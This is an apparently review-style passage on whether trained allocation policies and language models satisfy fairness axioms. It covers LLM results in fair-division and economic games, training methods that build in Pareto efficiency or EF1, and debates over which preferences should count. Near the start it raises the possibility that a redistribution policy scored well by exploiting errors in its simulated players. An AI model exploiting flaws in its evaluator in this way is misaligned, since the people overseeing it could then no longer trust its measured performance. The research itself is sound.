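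For the investment game, the preprint reports the virtual players' predicted votes in 15 contests, which matched the policy against each of three hand-written rules at five endowment levels. The predicted winner was correct in 14 of them. The exception was against the liberal egalitarian rule under the greatest inequality, where the policy was predicted to get 51.3 percent of the vote but got 43.5 percent from people. This is consistent with the policy exploiting an error in the virtual players, although an ordinary mistake in the model or chance could also explain it. Even when the predicted winner was right, the margin was sometimes far off. With equal endowments, the policy's predicted share against the same rule was 51.9 percent, but people gave it 64.5 percent.

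Trials with new human players are the best protection against policies that succeed only by exploiting virtual players. The policies' success in these trials makes that explanation very unlikely, at least for the rivals and endowments tested. But the trials can't show that training found the best policy. If a good policy scores too low with the virtual players, training discards it and it is never tested on humans.

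The trials were also short, and people might learn to take advantage of a policy over time. The common-pool researchers tested for this by having groups play three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second planner and fell under the proportional rule, so experience seemed to help under the planner. All participants came from the UK and the US, and the researchers did not test people who deliberately tried to defeat the policy. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such players might succeed, and that people who know their choices will train a policy might change those choices to influence it.

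## Do language models divide resources as people do?

The virtual players in the redistribution experiments learned from recorded games and can only play those games. Language models learn mainly from general text, including arguments about fairness and published reports of economic experiments, and can attempt any problem described in words. Developers then tune them on pooled comparisons, mostly of chatbot answers rather than divisions of money.

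Some researchers test released language models without modifying them. Others first adjust a model until its choices match people's in particular games, then check whether they also match in other games. Only the first kind of test shows whether a model learns people's ideas of fairness from text.

### Composing a division or picking one

Hosseini and Khanna gave the ten problems from the Bonn questionnaire to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division.

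The models differed from people most in how often they chose equal benefits. In the problem where three people could get either 45 each or 48, 60 and 52, about a third of the students chose the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In a problem with five units of money to hand out, 55.1 percent of the students used the money to make everyone equal. GPT-4o did so in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never.

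Claude gave envy-free answers 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for people. Hosseini and Khanna attribute this to Claude trying to give each person the single good they valued most and discarding the rest if necessary. Many students described a similar procedure. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that Claude was trying to prevent envy. Discarding a good that somebody values also violates strict efficiency.

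The answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the people or the goods. If the order of the people affects who gets what, the model violates anonymity. Comparing its answers with human answers would not reveal this, because a model could match the overall human percentages and still favour whoever is listed first.

Hosseini and Khanna then let the models pick from a menu of four or five divisions, taken mostly from the students' most popular answers. The results for the problem with 45 each were very different:

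| Who divided the goods | Format | Chose 45 each |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Composed an answer | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | Composed an answer | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Picked from a menu | over 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Composed an answer | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Picked from a menu | over 80% |

The menu also included the division that was better for all three people, so GPT-4o and Claude violated weak efficiency in most of their menu answers. Gemini and Llama almost never picked an equal division from any menu.

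GPT-4o and Claude hardly ever sacrifice efficiency for equality in open answers, but they usually do when choosing from menus. The result of an audit that used only one format would therefore depend on which one it used. Neither format gives a figure close to the students' 32.6 percent.

Part of the difference is probably that an equal division is hard to find among so many possible allocations. In their explanations, the models describe handing out goods one at a time to people who value them highly, which rarely produces equal benefits, and they often make mistakes when comparing values. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the others did worse. An open answer therefore reflects a model's ability to find an allocation as well as its preferences.

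A menu spares the model from searching for options, but it lets the tester decide which ones the model can choose from. GPT-3.5's consistency scores also depended on the format of the choice. An auditor should test the model in the format people will use, or report results for several formats if the use is unknown.

Newer models are much better at multi-step calculations, so the gap between the two formats may have narrowed. Nobody seems to have tested models from 2026 on the ten problems.

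### Recognising an axiom in a question

A model can also identify what an axiom requires without following it. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) list 64 elements of economic rationality, from transitivity to the axioms in Arrow's theorem. They wrote multiple-choice questions for 49 of them, each describing a decision with exactly one correct option. GPT-4 Turbo performed best of the 14 models they tested.

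A high quiz score shows that a model can identify the correct option when there is one. A request for a fair division has no single correct answer, so the model must also choose a criterion. A model could reliably identify the dominated option in a quiz and still propose a dominated division when asked to be fair. It could also satisfy an axiom without being able to explain it, as the averaging network for elections does with anonymity.

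Raman and colleagues let users choose whether the grading scheme rewards rational answers or answers that reproduce human biases. On questions people typically get wrong, the same answer could therefore earn a good grade under one scheme and a bad grade under the other.

### Tuning agents on recorded choices

*General Social Agents* uses GPT-4o to simulate people. The prompt gives each simulated person a score from 1 to 10 for self-interest, inequality aversion and concern for the total payoff. A search program tried 20 sets of three simulated people and kept the set whose choices best matched those of real people in six dictator games by Charness and Rabin.

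The researchers then tested these agents on 20 two-stage games from the same experiments. In these games, the first player either accepts a fixed outcome or lets the second player choose between two others. They also tested the agents on eight new three-player games, which 494 people also played.

The table shows the average gap between the share of people and the share of agents who chose an option. The last column, calculated from the published human choices, shows the gap for a rule that predicts an even split in every game.

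| Games | Untuned agents | Tuned agents | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for tuning | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| New three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 | – |

Tuning made the agents much more like people in the older games, but the improvement was large partly because the untuned agents were so inaccurate. The tuned agents were clearly more accurate than the even-split rule only when they played second. Their advantage over untuned agents was smallest in the new games. People split fairly evenly in seven of those eight games, so the even-split rule would probably have done well there too.

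The content of the ratings did matter. When the researchers replaced them with ratings for swimming ability, enthusiasm for taxidermy and love of a television comedy, tuning didn't improve the match at all.

The paper has stronger evidence for games about anticipating another player's move. The researchers tuned a separate set of agents on one such game, then tested them against the moves 4,249 people made in 1,490 new games, drawn at random from a population of 883,320. On average, the tuned agents gave the moves people made 1.54 times as much probability as the untuned model did, 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic prediction did, and 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess did.

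### An option that is worse for everyone

We cannot tell from average errors whether tuned agents avoid wasteful choices. The even-split rule is almost as accurate as the tuned agents on the six dictator games, but it would choose a dominated option half the time. In one of those games, which Charness and Rabin called Berk23, the dictator can take 200 and give the other player 800, or choose the dominated option, which leaves both with nothing. Every participant chose the first option.

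The tuned agents could have an average error of 0.20 across the six games whether they behaved perfectly in Berk23 or destroyed the money every time. The second possibility is unlikely, because two of the three simulated people are rated as having the highest possible self-interest and would lose 200 by destroying the money.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told four models to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about their own payoff. In the game Berk23, a model that cares only about fairness should leave both players with nothing, because their payoffs are then equal. DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B did not make this choice when told to care only about fairness, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently did.

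Horton and colleagues then mixed the personas to match people's choices in the six dictator games. In the best mix for GPT-4o, the fairness persona has a weight of 0.10, which implies that about one simulated person in ten would destroy the money. Tuned agents can therefore violate weak efficiency in a game where no participant did. In the mixes for the other three models, the fairness persona has no weight, and both remaining personas have a reason to take the money.

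(The two papers disagree about the labels in this game. *General Social Agents* states that everyone chose "Right", but Horton and colleagues record everyone as choosing "Left", which matches the original experiment. If "Right" is the dominated option, a rule that always chose "Right" would take it.)

The mixes roughly halved the average squared error on two-stage games, from 0.182 to 0.094. But predicting an even split in all 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games would give an error of about 0.08, so the mixes are still poor predictors.

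People sometimes choose dominated options in the two-stage games. In five of them, the second player could pick an outcome that was worse for both players, and between 3 and 12 percent did. In four others, she could raise the first player's payoff without lowering her own, and between 6 and 35 percent declined. To check whether tuned agents reproduce these choices, a researcher would need to compare the rates game by game, because the agents' average error of 0.15 as second player is larger than any of the first five rates.

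### People as lists of traits

A model can match the share of people who choose an option without matching any individual's choices. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) try to match both in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. A type vector is a list of trait ratings, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", which the researchers put into a language model's prompt. They used five traits (altruism, risk aversion, fairness, trust and strategic sophistication), which gives 3,125 possible vectors when all five are included.

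The human data cover 78,657 people in ten roles, including dictator, ultimatum proposer and ultimatum responder. Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 gave the same one or two answers almost every time in most roles, whereas people's choices varied widely. Mixtures of vectors with three traits came close to the human distribution in most roles.

The best three traits across all ten roles were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Fairness and altruism were not among them, although several roles involve sharing money. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not reveal people's motives. The fitted ratings therefore don't reliably show whether someone would waste money for the sake of equality.

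To match individuals, the researchers looked for one vector that fitted all of a person's choices, for each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. The median error was 28.8 percent of the range of possible choices without a vector and 13.2 percent with a single trait. For 448 people, no vector brought the average error to 10 percent or less.

The researchers also predicted each person's choice in a game they had not used to choose that person's vector. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game. Guessing that the person would do what a randomly selected person did gave an error 1.43 times the model's, so using the type vectors instead reduced the error by about 22 percent. This somewhat overstates the vectors' accuracy, because the researchers used whichever number of traits worked best for each game.

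The method does not seem to depend on GPT-4.1. Jackson and colleagues repeated the single-trait tests with four newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6, one Claude model and one DeepSeek model). The traits affected choices in much the same way, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 between each newer model and GPT-4.1. This shows that the models respond similarly to the same instructions, but they may still behave differently without them.

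### Differences between model generations

Without such instructions, models differ greatly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but not in games of cooperation such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. The players knew when the game would end, so standard game theory predicts that they never cooperate.

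| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

OpenAI's newer small models cooperated less, closer to the game-theoretic prediction, while Google's small models moved away from it. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini, so the decline does not extend to all of OpenAI's newer models. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time.

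People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot games. The models are not converging on that rate, although the comparison is rough because they played repeated games, some against programs with fixed strategies. The final round gives a closer comparison. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round of repeated games, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

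Following the game-theoretic prediction makes a model more efficient in some games but not in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who follow it get 1 point each when both could have had 3, which violates weak efficiency. In the ultimatum game, a responder who follows it accepts any positive offer, whereas many people violate weak efficiency by rejecting low offers and leaving both players with nothing.

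Models' ultimatum offers do not converge either. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, close to the human average of 40 percent, and that OpenAI's newest models offered less. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some models made offers close to the game-theoretic prediction, others made offers like people's, and a third group offered more than half. An offer above half leaves the proposer with less than the responder, so neither self-interest nor a wish for equality explains it.

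Generosity may have a common source within a model, even if it varies between models. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46.4 percent of the money in dictator games, compared with about 28 percent for people. They compared the model's internal activity when it was told to be generous with its activity when it was told to be selfish, then shifted the activity toward one or the other.

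The shift also affected games that the researchers had not used to find it. In a trust game, where a player hands over money in the hope of getting some back, the generous shift raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the money, and the selfish shift lowered it to 2.8 percent. In the ultimatum game, the generous shift raised the model's offers, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept, which made the model more likely to reject an offer and leave both players with nothing.

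## Can the properties be built into training, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to guarantee that a model satisfies an axiom can restrict the model's structure, replace the rule that combines people's preferences, change the training data, or add a constraint or penalty to training. Encouraging a desirable trait, such as generosity in Llama 3.1 8B, is not enough.

### A structure that cannot violate the axiom

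Power mean functions guarantee efficiency through their formula, and Koster's redistribution network guarantees anonymity through its architecture. *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) applies the same idea to dividing indivisible goods.

They could not guarantee envy-freeness, because when two people want a single good, whoever goes without envies the other. They instead used a weaker property, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). An allocation is EF1 if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy.

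The round robin procedure always produces an EF1 allocation if each person values a share at the sum of the values of its goods. People take turns in a fixed order, and each takes the good they value most among those left. A person never envies someone who picks later, because the earlier person chooses first in every round. The later person may envy the earlier one, but the envy disappears if we ignore the first good the earlier person took, because the later person then chose first in every round that followed.

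This works for any picking order, but the order affects who gets what. Take the two people who value three goods at 45, 20 and 35 (person 1) and at 35, 40 and 25 (person 2). If person 1 picks first, the benefits are 80 and 40, which add up to the highest possible total. If person 2 picks first, the result is the maximin allocation, with benefits of 45 and 65. Neither allocation is envy-free, but both are EF1.

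The network, called a neural round robin, learns the picking order from example allocations. It takes in everyone's valuations, computes an order and runs round robin. Ordinary round robin is hard to train through, because a small change in the network usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally changes the whole allocation. During training, the researchers replace each pick with a softmax, so that a person takes most of their favourite good and small fractions of the others. Afterwards they switch back to whole goods, so every allocation is EF1 regardless of what the network has learned.

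Maruo and colleagues tested the network on artificial data with 15 people and 5 goods, and with 30 people and 10 goods. The examples came from a rule that maximizes total value. The network's allocations were EF1 in every test and closer to the examples than those of round robin in a fixed order. The advantage was smaller with 30 people, because the network estimated the best order less accurately. The researchers also trained a different network with a penalty for envy, but it almost never produced an EF1 allocation. They tried only one penalty strength, so a heavier penalty might have worked better.

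The guarantee made it impossible to match the examples closely. Each artificial person valued all the goods almost equally, so the rule that produced the examples usually gave everything to whoever had the highest valuations. With 15 people and 5 goods, at least ten people get nothing, and they would envy anyone with two goods even if one were removed. EF1 therefore allows at most one good per person, so any EF1 rule must misplace four of the five goods whenever an example gives them all to one person. The loss of total value is much smaller with valuations like these, averaging about 6 percent for the best order and about 23 percent for an arbitrary one.

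EF1 also does not guarantee efficiency. Suppose one person values four goods at 10, 9, 8 and 7, and another values them at 20, 3, 2 and 1. If they take turns picking and the first person starts, the result satisfies EF1 and the benefits are 18 and 4. Giving the first good to the second person and the rest to the first would raise the benefits to 24 and 20 without causing envy. As Maruo and colleagues note, maximizing the product of everyone's benefits guarantees both EF1 and Pareto efficiency, but that rule is fixed and cannot learn from examples.

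### A different way to combine preferences

Fitting one linear score to many people's choices can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues propose replacing the fitting procedure with a voting rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority. Ranking by Copeland score satisfies the Pareto principle in ordinary elections, but a linear score may be unable to express the resulting ranking. The new rule therefore builds the ranking one position at a time:

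1. Find every pair of options on which all voters agree, and require the ranking to respect those preferences.
2. Among the options that some linear score can put first under these requirements, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Keep that option first, fill the second position in the same way, and continue to the end.

The rule satisfies the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts an option first if a majority of voters do, and a winner never loses by moving up on someone's ballot. But it can give two groups the same ranking separately and a different ranking when they are combined.

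The first step is essential because, as Ge and colleagues prove, a linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority preference must violate the Pareto principle for some ballots. Their proof uses five voters and nine options, each described by four features. Eight options are extremes, with a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth is a compromise, with a value of 1/5 on every feature.

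No linear score can rank the compromise first. The compromise scores a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute value among them. One of the extremes scores that full absolute value, so it ranks above the compromise.

For each extreme, Ge and colleagues construct a set of ballots on which all five voters prefer the compromise to that extreme. The sets all produce the same majority preferences, so the rule gives the same ranking for each. Whichever extreme that ranking puts above the compromise, it reverses a unanimous preference on at least one set.

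Other good voting rules can lose the Pareto property when their rankings must be linear. One example is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the voters.

Ge and colleagues did not run experiments, so it is unknown how much predictive accuracy the rule loses. The amount of computation is manageable, since the number of small optimization problems grows with the square of the number of options. Collecting the data may be harder, because the rule depends on identifying unanimous preferences, and one mistaken answer is enough to hide one. When Engelmann and Strobel offered an option that was best for all three people, 5 of 30 students chose something else.

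The resulting scores also predict choice frequencies poorly, because the rule treats a 51 percent majority like a 99 percent majority and allows any weights that produce the right order. A researcher would need another model to predict those frequencies.

A policy that randomizes between options needs a different version of the axiom. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the policy chooses the preferred option at least as often as the other. This requirement is weak, because a policy that chooses every option equally often satisfies it.

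### Richer models

Using a more flexible model with the usual fitting method does not guarantee the Pareto principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials and small neural networks can still violate it. Their results cover every penalty that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley-Terry penalty. In their polynomial case, the fit also violates majority consistency.

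The polynomial proof uses two features. Two-thirds of the voters want more of the first feature, and one-third want more of the second. The voters disagree on most comparisons, and there are enough options that only one polynomial fits best. That polynomial falls as either feature rises. Hollender and Kraiczy then add a near-copy of one option with slightly more of both features. Every voter prefers the copy, but the fitted model ranks it lower than the original.

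This construction uses 8 options for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the set of options is fixed, a developer can avoid the problem by giving each option its own score, which restores the Pareto guarantee of Noothigattu and colleagues. The theorems are more worrying for a policy that must score new options, because its model stays the same size while the number of possible options keeps growing.

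More detailed features can also expose disagreements that a single score cannot represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a model's avoidable prediction error into a part due to features that fail to distinguish options and a part due to preferences that no score can fit. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Even a model that can distinguish all three options predicts best by giving them equal scores, and so predicting 50 percent for every pair.

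In experiments with three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error with an intermediate number of features. If a richer set of features includes the old ones, a flexible enough model can ignore the additions, so the extra detail need not make the best fit worse. In that case, any increase in total error must come from limits on the fitted scores or from the training.

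### Better comparisons

For linear scores, Hollender and Kraiczy show that changing the data can restore the Pareto principle. They describe each comparison by the difference between its two options. If the options pay two players (5, 5) and (9, 2), the difference is 4 for player 1 and −3 for player 2. We can draw this as an arrow with a direction and a length. The Pareto guarantee holds under these conditions:

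- **Directions**: the arrows point in every direction equally often.
- **Lengths**: all arrows have the same length, or their lengths follow the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter.
- **Voters**: each voter's preferences are linear in the features, and at least two voters want different directions.
- **Penalty**: it is convex, never decreasing, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero.

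The guarantee covers comparisons that are not in the data. Under these conditions, for weights of a given size, a voter's penalty depends only on how closely the fitted direction matches the one she wants. If the fitted direction conflicts with a change that every voter wants, turning it toward that change brings it closer to what each voter wants and lowers every voter's penalty, so the original direction cannot have been the best fit.

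In the pooling example with payoffs of (5, 5), (6, 4) and (9, 2), two-thirds of the choosers wanted more for player 1 and one-third wanted more for player 2, but the fitted weights were both negative. With uniform data, the Bradley-Terry fit points toward the average of the choosers' directions, which gives player 1's payoff twice the weight of player 2's. The model then ranks (10, 10) above (5, 5), as every chooser does.

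Majority consistency still fails in this example. The majority cares only about player 1, so the fitted score would have to give player 2's payoff no weight. Instead, the score rises when player 1 loses one dollar and player 2 gains three. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every strictly convex penalty meeting the conditions above can fail in this way, even with uniform data. They doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, because it would require the score to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as soon as the second group passed 50 percent.

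The condition on lengths also matters, as the researchers show with a case in which the directions are uniform but the lengths depend on direction, and the Bradley-Terry fit again violates the Pareto principle. A developer can make all the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. This preserves linear voters' preferences but removes information about the stakes. If people make fewer mistakes when more money is involved, a model fitted to the rescaled differences cannot learn this.

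Hollender and Kraiczy did not measure how much data this approach would require. For payoffs to two players, an experimenter could cover all directions fairly easily, but ordinary dictator games with a fixed sum cover only one line, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Covering the hundreds of features in a language model would be much harder.

### Artificial consumers

Aguiar and Kashaev changed the data in another way, by training a model on artificial choices that satisfy GARP. They started with Chronos-2, Amazon's general forecasting model, and generated 50,000 artificial consumers who each spent 50 budgets on three goods. For each budget, they drew random ways to spend the money until one was consistent with that consumer's earlier choices. This gave the consumers a wide variety of preferences without requiring the researchers to choose a utility function.

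For each of the 154 people in the portfolio experiment, the tuned model received the person's first 35 choices and the prices in later rounds, then predicted the choices in those rounds. The errors below are average distances between predicted and actual choices.

| Rounds predicted | Random spending | Untuned model | Tuned model | Reduction from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
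| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The tuned model was about equally accurate over every period. The 31 percent reduction is larger because the untuned model did unusually badly on the first round, which has only one prediction per person.

Tuning helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Over ten rounds, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. Predictions were somewhat more accurate for people whose choices were more consistent, but consistency did not reliably predict whether tuning would help a particular person.

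It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GARP. The artificial data also taught the model how prices and budgets limit spending, which it could have learned from data on inconsistent consumers. Aguiar and Kashaev did not compare their model with one tuned on such data. They also did not report whether the tuned model's predictions satisfy GARP, and the training does not guarantee that they do. The participants were choosing investments for themselves, so the result may not carry over to choices about sharing money.

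### Constraints on the scores

Nasipuri and colleagues ask how far a linear score must bend to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each option's score:

r = θ₁ · (first feature) + θ₂ · (second feature) + … + slack

Suppose the only feature is how much of ten dollars a dictator gives away, and everyone prefers giving 5 to giving 0 or 10. A linear score cannot put 5 first, because it either rises or falls from 0 to 10. Adding a small positive slack to the score of the middle option allows 5 to rank first.

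The method finds the scores with the least total slack that put each preferred option ahead by at least a chosen margin. It enforces every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as it can without creating a cycle. The corrected scores satisfy the Pareto principle and majority consistency whatever the voters' preferences. By contrast, the rule of Ge and colleagues may return nothing if no linear score respects all the unanimous preferences.

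However, the guarantee covers only options in the data. If the dictator can later give 4 or 6 dollars, those options have no slack and the policy has to use the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, which reduces its violations but requires more slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on the *Machine Deliberation* data, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements on an issue. Each run used 500 issues, or 2,000 statements, each with 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed a preference.

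| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All | Seconds to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 |
| Slack plus charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 |

The standard fit therefore reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. The second version reduced all violations by 16.12 percentage points, or 92 percent. (The paper calls this a "16.12% reduction", which understates it.)

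The total slack in the second version was 0.0025, which is hard to judge by itself because the required margin was just 0.00001. A model that ignored the features and ranked the statements by slack alone would need a total of at most 0.02 for 500 issues with four statements each, so the features removed most of the need for slack.

These results probably understate how much enforcing the axioms hurts performance. The researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they used to fit the scores, and the model's 768 weights made those comparisons easy to fit. They also didn't compare how accurately each method predicts individual choices. The new method may be worse at predicting how many people will choose an option, because it imposes the same requirement for a 3–2 majority as for a 5–0 majority, while the Bradley-Terry fit uses the size of each majority.

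### Penalties for inconsistency

A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. One of the voting networks that Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained on axioms still failed anonymity in more than a fifth of elections, despite a penalty for it. Andrews proposes a penalty of 1 − CCEI for inconsistent choices, but nobody has measured how much it would reduce accuracy.

One objection is that the CCEI depends only on the worst inconsistency. If a policy has two unrelated pairs of contradictory choices that would score 0.75 and 0.80 separately, its CCEI is 0.75, and repairing the second pair would not change it. The penalty therefore rewards repairing only the first pair until its score reaches 0.80. Andrews discusses an alternative that measures how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistencies. This measure detects every GARP violation, but it can jump after a tiny change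 in a choice, which makes it awkward to use in training.

Aguiar and Kashaev also object that the developer must decide how heavily to weight the penalty. A light penalty may have little effect, and a heavy one could outweigh the human data. Participants in the portfolio experiment had an average CCEI of 0.87, so a policy with a score of 1 would be more consistent than most of the people it is meant to predict.

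Training on correct answers may improve consistency without a penalty. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded language models for forecasting events correctly. The models' forecasts became less contradictory, although consistency was not part of the reward. Choices about sharing money have no correct answers of this kind, so this approach cannot be used for them.

### When an axiom improves prediction

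An axiom can improve predictions when people mostly respect it but there are too few data to show this. In Engelmann and Strobel's envy game, 30 percent of students chose a dominated option. In a sample of only five choices from this game, a majority would be for the dominated option about one time in six, and a model trained on that sample could wrongly favor it. Requiring the model to score the dominating option higher would prevent this mistake. With 50 choices, the mistake would be very unlikely even without the requirement.

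A Bradley-Terry model's scores can satisfy the axiom by ranking the better option higher, while the model still predicts that 30 percent of people will choose the worse one. The restriction reduces accuracy on that comparison only when more than half of the choices go to the worse option, because the model cannot predict a share above 50 percent for that option.

Pooling participants' choices can hide this loss of accuracy. In the step-shaped experiment, requiring strict efficiency might reduce the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's choices only slightly, but it would make individual models of the seven selfish participants wrong about most of their choices, and collecting more data would not help.

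In the simplest problem, the students in Bonn most often chose to throw one good away. A neural round robin could never reproduce that answer either, because it always hands out every good. At best, it could match the 23 percent who gave the good to the second person instead of throwing it away.

Developers can use different restrictions for predicting people and for making decisions. Koster's team guaranteed anonymity and full payout in the redistribution policy, but let the virtual players imitate people's actual contributions. If the virtual players had been unable to make wasteful choices, the policy might have learned to rely on cooperation that real groups would not provide.

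## When does a violation count against the model?

A developer who builds an axiom into a policy assumes that violating it would be wrong. But everyone affected may want a choice that wastes money, and a widely held principle of fairness may sometimes require an outcome that is worse for everyone. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to excuse such violations.

### Money and preferences

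Suppose a policy can pay Rosa and Tom $5 each, or pay Rosa $6 and Tom $10. Both dislike inequality, so each scores an outcome by taking their own pay in dollars and subtracting 1.5 points for every dollar of the gap, whoever is ahead. With $5 each, both score 5. With $6 and $10, each subtracts 6 points, so Rosa scores 0 and Tom scores 4. Both therefore prefer $5 each. Choosing $5 each violates weak efficiency if the tester measures money, but choosing $6 and $10 violates it if the tester measures preferences.

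This defence of the smaller division works only if Tom, the richer person, has such an extreme dislike of inequality that he subtracts more than 1.25 points per dollar of the gap. Otherwise, he doesn't prefer $5 each. The Fehr-Schmidt equation and Charness and Rabin's definition of difference aversion both keep this weight below 1. Someone with a weight above 1 would destroy her own money just to narrow the gap. Some people do this, but such choices made up only about 8 percent of those that Fisman and colleagues analysed in the step-shaped experiment. That is too few to justify assuming that both recipients feel this way.

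Usually the two people disagree. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 prefers that both get nothing, while the proposer wants her to accept. Since they don't both prefer acceptance, the rejection passes the weak test. Anyone who picks her favourite option passes, because no alternative can be better for everyone if none is better for her. If we infer people's preferences from their choices and count them all, no chooser can fail. The weak test is still informative about a policy, because a policy is not one of the people whose preferences count.

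The strict test can still detect waste by individual choosers. The seven selfish people in the step-shaped experiment often left the other person with less money, apparently out of indifference. The other person presumably wanted the money, so these choices were wasteful by either measure. The three people who tried to beat the other person got something they wanted from that person's loss, so their choices were wasteful only when measured in money.

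### Which preferences should count

One reply is that a wish to see others do worse should carry no weight. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi defined social welfare in terms of people's preferences but excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) argues that we should try to clean up objectionable preferences before we abandon preferences for a theory of rights.

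The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for herself. He would ignore external preferences, which concern what other people get, even when they are kind. These exclusions lead to different verdicts on Rosa and Tom:

| Preferences that count | Rosa prefers | Tom prefers | Inefficient choice |
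|---|---|---|---|
| All | $5 each | $5 each | $6 and $10 |
| All except envy | $6 and $10 | $5 each | Neither |
| Personal only | $6 and $10 | $6 and $10 | $5 each |

In the second row, Rosa's dislike of the gap counts as envy, but Tom's doesn't because he is ahead. The third row gives the same result as a test that uses money. Measuring efficiency in money therefore isn't neutral, because it ignores whether people want each other to do well or badly.

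Someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and people who argue for a particular rule tend to assume that it is right. Dworkin argued that including external preferences is "double counting," because a person's prospects would then depend on how much others like or respect him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that excluding them undercounts the people who hold them. Chang eventually accepts Dworkin's distinction, but concedes that the charge of double counting persuades only those who already think external preferences should not count.

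Counting every preference can have worse consequences. Chang discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a minority unpleasant. If the majority is large enough, its combined displeasure can outweigh the harm of expelling the minority. Giving hostile preferences less weight only raises the number of hostile people required; at a tenth of the normal weight, the majority would need to be ten times as large. Chang concludes that a liberal theory should exclude such preferences entirely.

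A developer who accepted this conclusion would still have trouble applying it to a fitted preference model, because the choice data don't include motives. Rosa may envy Tom, or she may think that unequal pay is unjust. The estimates may not even identify how much envy to remove. The envious altruist and the more self-interested person constructed from Stanley and colleagues' equation make identical choices. Both prefer an outcome where each player gets 2 points to one where they get 2 and the other player gets 4. If we delete the envy term from both descriptions, the altruist wants the other player to have 4, while the self-interested person doesn't care. The same choices therefore lead to different "laundered" preferences, depending on which of the equivalent sets of weights the researcher estimated.

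### Rewarding effort

Envy and generosity are preferences about what others receive. People also judge how a distribution came about, and often think that those who contribute more deserve more. A method of policy assessment is welfarist if it depends only on how well off each person is, so a method that gives these judgments independent weight is non-welfarist. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that such a method conflicts with even weak Pareto efficiency.

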